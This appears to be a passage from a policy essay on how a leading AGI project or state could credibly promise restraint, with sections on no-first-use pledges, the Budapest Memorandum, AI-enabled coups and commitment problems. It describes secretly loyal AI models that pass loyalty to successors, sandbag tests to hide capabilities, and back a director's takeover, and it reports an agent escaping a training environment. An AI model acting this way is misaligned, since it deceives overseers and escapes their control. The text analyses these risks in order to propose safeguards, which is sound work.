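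An advantage of Rideout is that the United States can begin without trusting anyone. But if only the United States becomes hard to attack, its rivals may feel more vulnerable and might attack before the defences are ready. A promise of restraint would complement the strategy by giving rivals a reason to see American defences as purely protective. Of these policies, only restraint addresses what the leader should do if it gains a decisive advantage anyway.

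### Six hard cases

Governments already have several short phrases for promises of this kind. A project could promise not to launch a first strike, which Patell and Guest define as an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They also suggest promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, which usually means leaving a state to control its own territory and choose its own government. A third option is promising to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. The table shows what each promise would forbid.

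| Case | "No first strike" | "Respect for sovereignty" | "Defensive use only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack that disables a rival's nuclear forces | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it unless the rival attacked first |
| Covert influence on an election | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it if the promise covers only weapons |
| Economic coercion | Allows it | Unclear | Allows it if the promise covers only weapons |
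| Defence of an ally | Allows driving out the attacker, but not disarming it | Allows it, if both sides agree whose territory it is | Allows it if aggression includes attacks on allies |
| Disabling a rival's AI project | Allows it unless it also prevents retaliation | Forbids it | Forbids it unless the project counts as aggression |
| A weapon that AI designed but does not operate | Forbids some uses, but not building it | Forbids some uses, but not building it | Forbids some uses, but not building it |

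A disarming cyberattack would be the clearest breach, but a careless definition could leave it out. Patell and Guest cite an American bill from 2014 that would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last, or are expected by the president to last, more than a week. An AI system that disabled a country's missiles in an hour might not meet either condition. The promise should therefore rule out leaving a country unable to defend itself, regardless of the weapons or soldiers involved.

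**Covert influence on an election** could replace a government without violence. A promise to respect sovereignty forbids it, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. American law requires the president to tell congressional committees about covert action, but Patell and Guest describe exceptions that could keep most members uninformed indefinitely. The promise should distinguish secret manipulation from open persuasion, since governments routinely criticise one another in public.

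**Economic coercion** is harder to define. Suppose the leader's AI has invented most new medicines, and the leader refuses to sell them to a country until that country gives up a military base. The country's existence may not be at risk, so restraint in Patell and Guest's sense might allow this. A ban on all economic pressure would rule it out, but would also prevent the leader from imposing sanctions on an aggressor. The leader could instead promise never to withhold food, medicine or essential services, while keeping its other trade measures.

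**Defending an ally** is the most dangerous exception. Patell and Guest note that the American government partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as helping to defend another nation, and that a government could use the same reasoning to overpower a rival. Taiwan would be a particularly difficult case because China considers the island its own territory and would call an American defence of it an attack on Chinese sovereignty. The leader would have to name the places it intends to defend and promise to stop an invasion without destroying the invader's government.

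**Disabling a rival's AI project** is the case all three phrases handle worst, because each side can call its own sabotage defensive. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh outlines a "Plan B" in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on safety research, while sabotaging projects that refuse to cooperate, such as Chinese ones. Marsh much prefers an international agreement and warns that sabotage could plausibly lead to a world war. A rival would want the leader to rule out sabotage explicitly. If the leader insists on an exception for projects that might lose control of their AI, someone else should decide when it applies.

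A promise about how AI systems behave might not cover weapons that AI designed but does not operate. A developer might train its models to refuse to take part in any attack, but an air force could still drop a bomb that the models had helped to design months earlier. Governments might also disagree about how much help from AI makes a weapon "AI-derived". They could avoid both problems by promising not to disarm or overthrow other states with any weapon, however they developed it.

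Taken together, the cases suggest a promise along these lines:

> We will not disarm, conquer or overthrow the government of any state that has not attacked us or an ally on this list. If a state does attack, we will use only the force needed to stop it. We will not secretly interfere in elections, withhold food, medicine or essential services to extract concessions, or disable another country's AI projects unless the outside body named here agrees. This applies whatever technology we use and whoever acts for us.

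The promise still contains terms people could dispute, such as "needed" and "attack". But a foreign government could point to a specific sentence the leader had broken, which it could not do with a general promise to be peaceful.

### Nuclear no-first-use pledges

China promised on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". The promise is clear and has no exceptions, but it covers only nuclear weapons, so China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 did not break it.

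China has so far kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but it has never had an advantage large enough to make a first strike attractive. Foreign experts who believed the pledge could also cite China's forces, which for decades were small and better suited to retaliation than to a surprise attack. Katzke and Futerman note that China's recent nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on the pledge, although China's stated policy has not changed.

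The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. NATO governments gave the pledge little weight, and East German military records that emerged after the Cold War described exercises in which the Warsaw Pact used nuclear weapons early. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, after its conventional forces had become much weaker. The government behind a dominant AGI project would be growing stronger instead, but it would also have to keep a promise it had made in a different military position.

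### The Budapest assurances to Ukraine

Ukraine inherited roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept control of the codes for launching them. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they undertook to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
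- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter
- refrain from economic coercion designed to gain advantages over it
- seek help for it from the UN Security Council if someone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies
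- consult one another if questions arose about these commitments

These promises cover more of the hard cases than any of the three short phrases, but they specify no consequences for a signatory that breaks them. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances", because "guarantees" might have implied that the United States would fight for Ukraine as it would for a NATO ally.

Ukrainian leaders had pushed for stronger commitments, and some foreign experts were sceptical. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons, because no other state would give it a meaningful guarantee against Russia. Ukraine's decision to sign is therefore weak evidence that its leaders trusted Russia, especially since the country was in a deep economic crisis, could not easily have taken control of the weapons, and wanted Western aid.

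Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. When Ukraine asked for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum in March 2014, Russia did not attend. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. In 2022 he called the invasion self-defence under the UN Charter, an exception the memorandum allowed. As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia could veto any resolution against it.

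A dominant project could use the same excuses to break its promise. The promise should therefore state that it still holds after a change of government on either side, and that the project cannot judge its own claim of self-defence. But better wording would not have stopped Russia. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine weapons, but even these measures would be difficult to use against a state with a decisive advantage. The main lesson is that a rival should ask for evidence or protection before giving up its defences, since Ukraine handed over its last warheads by 1996 and could not get them back.

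### The case for using the lead

Some people think a democratic state with a decisive advantage should not leave dictatorships alone. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, thanks to technology such as guided weapons and better sensors. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner as saying the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

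Aschenbrenner would not use the advantage to conquer China. Under the proposed offer of non-interference in return for non-proliferation, a dictator could stay in power but could not build superintelligence. If a country refused, enforcing the limits might mean attacking its data centres, which would conflict with the promise of non-interference.

There are serious reasons to limit a promise not to use the advantage against other states. A dictator with superintelligence might be able to suppress all opposition permanently. An AI leader that waits might also lose its chance to act. In one version of Patell and Guest's model, a leader that leaves its advantage unused may later face a rival with powerful AI of its own. A promise to respect sovereignty can also protect governments that do terrible things to their own people. If a regime began a genocide and the AI leader could stop it with few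 casualties, keeping the promise would be very hard to defend.

On the other hand, Katzke and Futerman think that Amodei's public calls for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American plan to win such a race by constraining China could help start one.

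Using the lead might also harm the leading state more than its supporters expect. Delaney points out that a state could be almost certain to get its way and still suffer heavy losses. Besides the danger from any surviving missiles, a confrontation would divert resources from economic growth and sacrifice the gains from trade.

The case for using the lead is much stronger for limited aims, such as preventing a genocide or the construction of an uncontrollable AI, than for reforming dictatorships in general. Many countries might support the limited aims, and an outside body could authorise them. A general right to reform dictatorships has no obvious limit, because the leader would decide which governments qualified and could call any country that opposed it a dictatorship.

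### What an honest declaration of that aim would say

A government that intends to constrain dictatorships could simply announce that it will "defend democracy". Its own citizens might take this to mean protecting allies from invasion, while foreign rulers took it to mean regime change. An honest declaration would state which governments it applied to, what they would have to do, and what would happen if they refused. A version of Aschenbrenner's plan might read:

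> If we gain a decisive advantage, we will not allow any government outside our coalition to build superintelligence. We will ask each government to accept inspections and will share civilian benefits with those that agree. If a government refuses, we will disable its AI data centres, by force if necessary. We will not remove the government or take its territory. These limits will end when an international body takes over enforcing them.

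A government that wanted elections or the release of political prisoners would have to add those demands. It would also have to say whether it would go to war over them, and how many deaths it was prepared to cause.

Publishing such a statement would be dangerous, since the governments it named would have a strong reason to attack before the leader became too powerful. But silence would not hide the aim for long. Aschenbrenner published the argument in 2024, and foreign officials can reasonably assume that some people in Washington agree with it. If the government's real aim is limited to AI, the explicit statement might frighten a dictator less than "defend democracy" would, because it promises to leave the regime in place. If its real aim is to remove the regime, no honest wording will reassure the dictator, and the government has to decide whether that aim is worth the risk of a preventive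 war.

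## Promises to limit the project's own power

A country can keep every promise to its neighbours and still stop being a democracy, because the managers of a dominant project, or the government that controls them, could use its AI against courts, voters and political opponents at home. To guard against this, the project could promise to limit what people may do with its AI, who may give it orders, how long any special powers last, and how capable its systems become.

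### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and a workforce. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence spreads power through society. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak an illegal order, and workers can strike. If AI does their jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

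Suppose a coup needs ten officers, and each has a 50% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is 1 in 1,024. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all respond to the same order in the same way, so the chance is about 50%. Real officers are a weaker check than these odds imply, because they influence one another and plotters often succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won. But a leader who controls the model's training could also raise the copies' chance of joining from 50% to near certainty.

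Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups easier:

- **AI that is openly loyal to one leader.** An army in a hurry might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict.
- **AI with secret loyalties.** A chief executive whose engineers are all AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them controlled weapons.
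- **AI that only a few people can use.** A small group might have far better help with planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design than anyone trying to stop them.

None of these has to begin with a plot. For example, a company might drop ethical restrictions on the AI systems it uses as engineers because its managers think the restrictions harm productivity. The AI would then follow unethical but legal instructions, including some that could later make a coup possible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI much more capable than the systems available then.

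### Routes to a coup and rules against them

Forethought wants developers to put rules against coups in their model specifications and in their contracts with governments. The table lists the main routes to power that Forethought identifies, along with the rules meant to block them.

| Route | How it could work | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed chain of command | Military AI obeys one leader even when the order is illegal | No single person may control enough military AI to stage a coup |
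| Secret loyalties | Military AI passes its security tests but answers to someone outside the chain of command | AI must refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and armies must use several independent AI providers |
| Hacking | A small group seizes some military systems and disables others | Governments, AI projects and essential services must use the best hacking AI to improve their defences first |
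| A secret military build-up | AI designs and builds weapons without human workers who might report it | Weapons development must have substantial government oversight |
| Erosion of democracy | A government uses AI to monitor its opponents and enforce laws selectively | Government AI must not serve partisan interests |

The rule about several providers restores some of the independence that human officers had. If the ten systems in the earlier example came from two companies whose models responded independently, the chance that all ten would join the coup would fall from 50% to 25%. With four companies it would be about 6%.

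These rules would matter even before an army was fully automated. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Democracy could also weaken without military force. Forethought compares AI to oil, which lets some governments neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies might do the same.

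### What the AI may do

A project could promise to restrict the use of its AI in words like these:

> Our systems will refuse to help anyone, including our own managers and our government, take or keep power illegitimately. They will also refuse to help anyone evade our security or give an AI secret loyalties.

Anthropic has published a similar rule in its constitution for Claude, its family of AI models. The company asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks for that help. Its reasoning resembles Forethought's. Past power grabs needed many people's cooperation, and Anthropic wants Claude to provide a similar check by refusing. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone is acquiring it, whether courts, elections or other institutions can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

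The reference to Anthropic matters because a developer's own managers can change the model. But those managers could avoid the rule by using a version of the model without it. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies can use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions. The promise should therefore cover every version of a system, including those used only inside the company.

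Someone could also divide a plot into harmless-looking tasks. A request to find weak points in a computer network looks much the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Forethought recommends that projects keep records and review them for patterns across many sessions, since a model may not recognise a plot from one conversation.

Forethought includes the simpler rule that the AI must obey the law, but that rule is not enough by itself. A ruler who controls the legislature can change the law, and in a constitutional crisis authorities may disagree about what the law requires. A leader could also use AI to write a convincing legal justification. Some dangerous acts, such as inserting secret loyalties, may not be illegal at all, so the promise has to name them separately.

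### Who may give it orders

A second promise could restrict the people in charge:

> Nobody, including the chief executive, may use our unreleased systems without monitoring. Any military or police use needs the approval of three officials, and the head of government can dismiss no more than one of them.

Without the last condition, a leader could keep replacing officials until three agreed. If one candidate in five would approve an illegal order, the leader would need about fifteen appointments on average. A chief executive might instead demand an exemption from monitoring by arguing that monitoring slows work or creates legal risks, and a head of state could cite national security. Staff could object, but they would have less influence if AI could replace them.

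Restricting access can also make a coup easier. If only five people may use the best model, criminals cannot misuse it, but those five gain an advantage over everyone else. Forethought therefore wants the public to have access to AI that is good at general intellectual work and strategy. If that is too dangerous, it wants access for many people inside the project, the project's auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. A legislator investigating the project could then get advice from an AI as good as the one advising the project's managers.

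The promise should specify who must have access to the project's AI systems as well as who must not. Systems that can hack or design weapons need tighter restrictions than systems that only give general advice, but someone outside the project still has to know how capable the restricted systems are.

### How long special powers last

A project might need exclusive control of a new system while it tests the system or repairs weaknesses in other people's computers. It could promise to give up that control:

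> We will have exclusive use of a new system for at most 60 days. After that, the legislature and our auditors will have equal access. Only a public vote of the legislature can extend the period, by 30 days at a time.

The project could avoid ever sharing its best system by building a better one every 50 days, since each new system would restart the count. To prevent this, the project could promise to count the days from when it first gained a large lead over everyone else, and to keep counting while the lead lasted.

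A period of special powers that seems short may still be too long. Forethought expects that one project's AI will eventually be able to do more of the thinking behind military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. In those months, a government could build weapons or rewrite election law, and these changes would outlast its special powers. The promise should therefore forbid such permanent changes while the special powers last.

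Crises make time limits especially hard to keep. In the Roman Republic, an emergency dictator normally served for no more than six months. Sulla took the office in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. A government with advanced AI could cite a war or a pandemic each time its powers were due to end, or create an emergency by hacking and blame another country. Legislators would need their own evidence of the emergency before voting to extend those powers.

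### How capable the system may become

A project can also promise not to build a system above a certain level of capability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such limits for all leading AI companies in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

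Altman and Brockman wrote in a post that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

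Downes is right that a limit without a number does not yet forbid anything, but OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. It says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted training environment, and that this put it at a real disadvantage against its competitors.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on this and other measures.

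Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company whose model had reached the limit could therefore keep improving it through reinforcement learning.

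A more definite promise might be:

> We will not train a system that scores above the published limits on these named tests, at any stage of training, until outside auditors confirm that people can monitor and stop it.

The project could get around even this limit by running more copies of a permitted system. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies, if each were as efficient as a human brain. A million AI workers that each stayed within the limit could still replace much of a government, so the project would also have to limit the total computing power it used.

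Capability limits could reduce the concentration of power if every company kept to them, because other companies would have time to catch up with the leader. Altman and Brockman also say that commercial competition helps prevent such concentration, and OpenAI has written elsewhere that it does not want a few companies, governments or individuals to hold too much power. But their two principles put few limits on how permitted systems are used. A government could use an AI well below the threshold to identify and arrest its critics. The threshold is also based on human ability, but a coup may depend more on how the plotters' AI compares with everyone else's.

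Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. On the same day as OpenAI, he made a narrower promise, which Reece (2026) quotes in *Today's AI safety posts*. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. This is meant to stop each new model from immediately improving the next, and to give researchers time to study it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

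Fourteen days is easy to count, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts. Amodei acknowledges that the period is much shorter than the 60 days or more he had discussed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Monitoring computing power could also reveal a manager who was diverting it to a private project.

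### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

These promises assume that people will still give the orders. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases, although he had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge.

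Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposed letting AI govern but thought it could often be right to let AI complete a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills also reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

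The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found Amodei's answer consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative to a handover. The only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that would be better than a handover is not building superintelligence.

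A promise of "human control" is incomplete for citizens worried about a coup because it does not specify which humans will have control. An AI that obeys a dictator's every command is also under human control. Amodei's reference to democratic processes addresses this more directly, but his distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply. For example, an AI that decides who receives a hospital bed is completing a task, but many people would expect a public official to answer for that decision. A declaration could avoid this problem by listing the decisions that only people may make, such as whether to arrest someone, open fire or postpone an election.

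Weapons are a particularly difficult case. Amodei argued in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. But such weapons would also replace soldiers who might refuse to take part in a coup. Forethought would therefore want autonomous weapons to refuse some orders, even when a commander insisted the orders were legal. That gives an AI some power over people, and many officers would be reluctant to trust its judgement.

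The project could keep the AI's power small by allowing it to refuse and report an order, but not to act against the person who gave it. A mistaken refusal could still lead to deaths in a war. But it would damage democracy less than mistaken obedience during a coup, because people could overrule the refusal through a procedure that required several officials to agree.

### Command of a government-led project

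A government that ran its own AGI project would control both the AI and the army. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the American government should start one, but recommends safeguards in case it does. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject important decisions, especially about training new models or giving them wider permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff could also register formal dissent anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it.

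The project would prepare for threats from abroad and for an attempt by insiders to seize power. It would also plan how to use a decisive advantage without violence while letting its adversaries keep their sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse admits this may be impossible, in which case the project should be willing to prioritize diplomacy.

A dominant AGI project could declare that its director cannot train a new model without the board's consent. This would be a meaningful limit because the board's authority would come from Congress. But experts in AI risk may be poor judges of whether an order to monitor journalists is lawful, so a court should decide that. People outside the project should also control the plan for responding to a power grab, in case the director is the one attempting it.

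Forethought describes a scenario in which the government creates "Project Prometheus" in 2030 and gives its director broad authority. The director gradually replaces the researchers with obedient AI systems and has them make all later models secretly loyal. Nobody else has AI good enough to detect this, and the army installs the models in its drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director sends robots to surround the White House.

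Declaring that the project is "under civilian control" would not stop a civilian director from misusing its power, or an elected president from using military AI to stay in office. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI should pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto the orders. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left the release of atomic weapons to the president alone.

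Belfield proposes spreading control across countries through a partnership. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs together at highly secure sites. Belfield argues that this could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. The partners would begin with a pilot project, expand it gradually, and later bring in the remaining projects.

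The partnership could declare that no member may use its systems for military or police purposes without the others' consent. Allied governments would then partly replace the check that soldiers and officials provide today when they refuse orders. But their refusal would be effective only if they controlled something essential, such as part of the computing power. If every important computer were in the United States, the US government could ignore them.

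Merging all the remaining projects would also leave armies with only one provider. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A government that considers centralisation necessary should say which risks it wants to reduce and when it would allow independent projects again.

### Who decides what the limits mean

A sceptic could object that a project limiting itself still decides what its limits mean. OpenAI would judge whether its own safeguards were sufficient, and a president's lawyers would decide which uses of AI were partisan. A company that trains its AI to refuse "illegitimate" requests can change the training if it dislikes the refusals.

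Precise wording reduces this problem, since anyone can count 14 days or three signatures. But outsiders also need evidence of what happened, and the project controls most of it. Forethought warns that a small group could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests to hide its capabilities from everyone else. Auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code used to train it. They would also need powerful AI of their own, because a much more advanced project could hide things from them.

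Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. A government cannot change a company's contract terms by itself. Many people who would seize power if it were easy might not try if it were hard. Since nobody yet knows who will be able to stage a coup, even powerful people have reason to support rules against one.

The point about contracts is the least reassuring. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US government compel companies to accept some defence contracts, though how far this power extends to AI is disputed. The argument from uncertainty is good today but will weaken once one person or company is clearly ahead. The argument about opportunists holds up better, because a chief executive who had to dismiss the auditors, rewrite the model specification and switch off the monitoring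 would give other people several chances to notice and object.

A project could make those warnings more useful by promising to publish any change to its limits, including a new interpretation, 90 days before it takes effect, and to make the change only if a named outside body agrees. The delay would help only while enough human soldiers, officials and engineers remained in their jobs to refuse to cooperate.

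## Why a promise made before dominance may not hold afterwards

A project makes its promises while others can still punish it. Staff can resign, governments can close its data centres, and a rival state can attack. But the project would have to keep its most important promises later, when it might be too strong for anyone to punish. The credibility of a declaration therefore depends on what would make the project keep its word at that point.

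### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that no higher authority enforces agreements between states, so a state may be unable to bind itself and may later have good reasons to break its word. If those reasons are strong enough, two states may go to war even though a peaceful deal exists that both would prefer.

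Powell makes the argument in algebra, but an example with invented numbers illustrates it. Suppose two states share territory worth 100. A war would destroy a fifth of its value, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The weaker state has a 30% chance of winning today, so war is worth 24 to it and 56 to its rival. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives the weaker state 40 and the stronger one 60.

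But the weaker state is rising, and its chance of winning will soon be 80%. War will then be worth 64 to it, so it will no longer settle for 40. Its rival will then be able to keep at most 36, but can expect 56 by attacking now. If the rival cares enough about the long run, it attacks. The rising state can't prevent this by promising to be content with 40, because both sides know it won't be.

If the rising state's chance of winning were going to reach only 50%, war would be worth 40 to it, and it could still accept the original deal. The rival would keep 60 and have no reason to fight. In Powell's model, a patient state attacks if its opponent's expected payoff from war would rise by more than the war would destroy. The war destroys 20, and the opponent's payoff rises by 40 in the first case and 16 in the second.

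In the extreme case, where the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, it would be almost certain to win a war and might lose very little by fighting. It could therefore get more by force than from almost any agreement.

Neither state in the example is lying or misinformed. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee its good behaviour and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates. More openness doesn't solve this problem and can make war more likely. Powell points out that Hitler's occupation of what was left of Czechoslovakia made Britain more certain about its opponent and therefore readier to fight. A project can correct a mistaken fear by declaring its intentions, but if the fear is reasonable, it has to change something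 besides what it says.

### Changes in power and in intentions

Patell and Guest divide the problem into two parts, the first of which they call the power shift problem. A state's present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and a penalty that would deter it today may not deter it later. A fine of $100 billion would hurt most governments now, but it might seem trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times larger because of AI.

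Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why a rising state's good behaviour is poor evidence of its intentions. A hostile state that is still weak has a strong incentive to cooperate, because cooperation lets it grow without provoking opposition. In the early 2000s, China had not yet seriously tried to overturn the international order, but some American observers argued that a hostile China would have behaved the same way.

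As a rising state grows more powerful, its promise not to fight over an island becomes less believable, but a threat to fight becomes more believable because the state will be even better able to fight in ten years.

The second part is the type shift problem. In game theory, a player's type is a set of traits that other players cannot observe. Here it means how much a state would want to use a decisive advantage to destroy its rivals. Most models of signalling assume that types stay fixed, but a government's type may change after an election, or because holding power changes the people in office.

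Suppose each election has a 10% chance of producing a government that would use the advantage. After four elections, the chance that at least one such government has held office is about 34%, even if the government that made the promise was completely honest. Appointing officials with long records of restraint would help a little, but nobody has a record of restraint with that much power.

A large enough penalty for breaking the promise might solve the power shift problem, but solving the type shift problem also requires the promise to bind people who never made it and may despise it.

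### A game between a leader and its rival

Patell and Guest describe the problem as a simple game. They use letters for the payoffs, and the numbers here are illustrations:

1. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which, but its rival does not. A restrained leader would gain nothing by dominating the rival, and an aggressive one would gain 100.
2. The leader decides whether to promise restraint.
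3. The rival attacks or waits. An attack costs each side 30 and ends the game.
4. If the rival waits, the leader obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses 100. If it does not, both sides finish with 0.

Suppose first that a leader can make or break the promise without penalty. Both a restrained leader and an aggressive one would make it, because each would lose 30 in a war, whereas if believed the restrained leader would finish with 0 and the aggressive one would gain 100. Being believed is therefore worth 30 to the restrained leader and 130 to the aggressive one, so the leader with worse intentions has more reason to sound peaceful. Because both would make the same promise, it doesn't help the rival tell which kind of leader it faces.

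The leader can try to commit itself by arranging to lose more if it breaks its promise. The table shows what each kind of leader would get after the rival has waited.

| Cost of breach | Restrained leader keeps promise | Restrained leader breaks it | Aggressive leader keeps promise | Aggressive leader breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 10, the aggressive leader breaks its promise and still gains 90. With a penalty of 100, it gains nothing by breaking its promise, and Patell and Guest assume that the leader then keeps its word. Tying hands therefore works only if the penalty for breach is at least as large as the gain from domination.

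When the penalty is 100, both kinds of leader still make the same promise, so the rival can't tell them apart. It no longer needs to, because the penalty would keep even an aggressive leader from using the advantage.

Patell and Guest find one situation in which the promise does distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. An aggressive leader might worry so much about leaving its advantage unused and letting the rival build its own powerful AI that it would prefer to fight straight away. With the numbers above, it would have to rate that danger at 30 or more, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 130. Only a restrained leader would then promise restraint. But the rival would attack any leader that refused to promise, so its better information would not prevent a war with an aggressive leader.

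The game also assumes that a leader that breaks its promise is certain to be penalized. If the leader sees only a 50% chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to be 200 to deter it as much as a certain penalty of 100. Dominance weakens the deterrent further, because it increases what the leader could gain by breaking the promise and reduces the chance that anyone could penalize it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

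A costly signal is a statement or action that an insincere speaker would avoid because of the losses it brings. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) identified two more by asking when the state bears the loss and whether its size depends on what the state does later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples concern AI policy in general, not promises by a dominant project.

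| Signal | When the state pays | Whether the cost depends on its conduct | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing rules, large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
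| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some or all of the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

In Patell and Guest's game, sunk costs can't prove that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would spend any amount that a restrained one would. Suppose the leader tries to show good faith by spending 20 on something useless to it. A restrained leader would do this, since losing 20 is better than losing 30 in a war. An aggressive leader would too, because it would still expect to gain 80. If the amount rose to 40, the restrained leader would rather accept the war, but the aggressive leader would be willing to spend up to 130.

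Instalment costs have the same defect, because the leader owes them whether or not it keeps its promise. A government might agree to pay for foreign inspectors every year, but an aggressive one would pay for as long as it needed to look peaceful. Quek adds that a state may be able to stop paying some kinds of instalment. It would then need a further commitment to convince others that it would keep paying.

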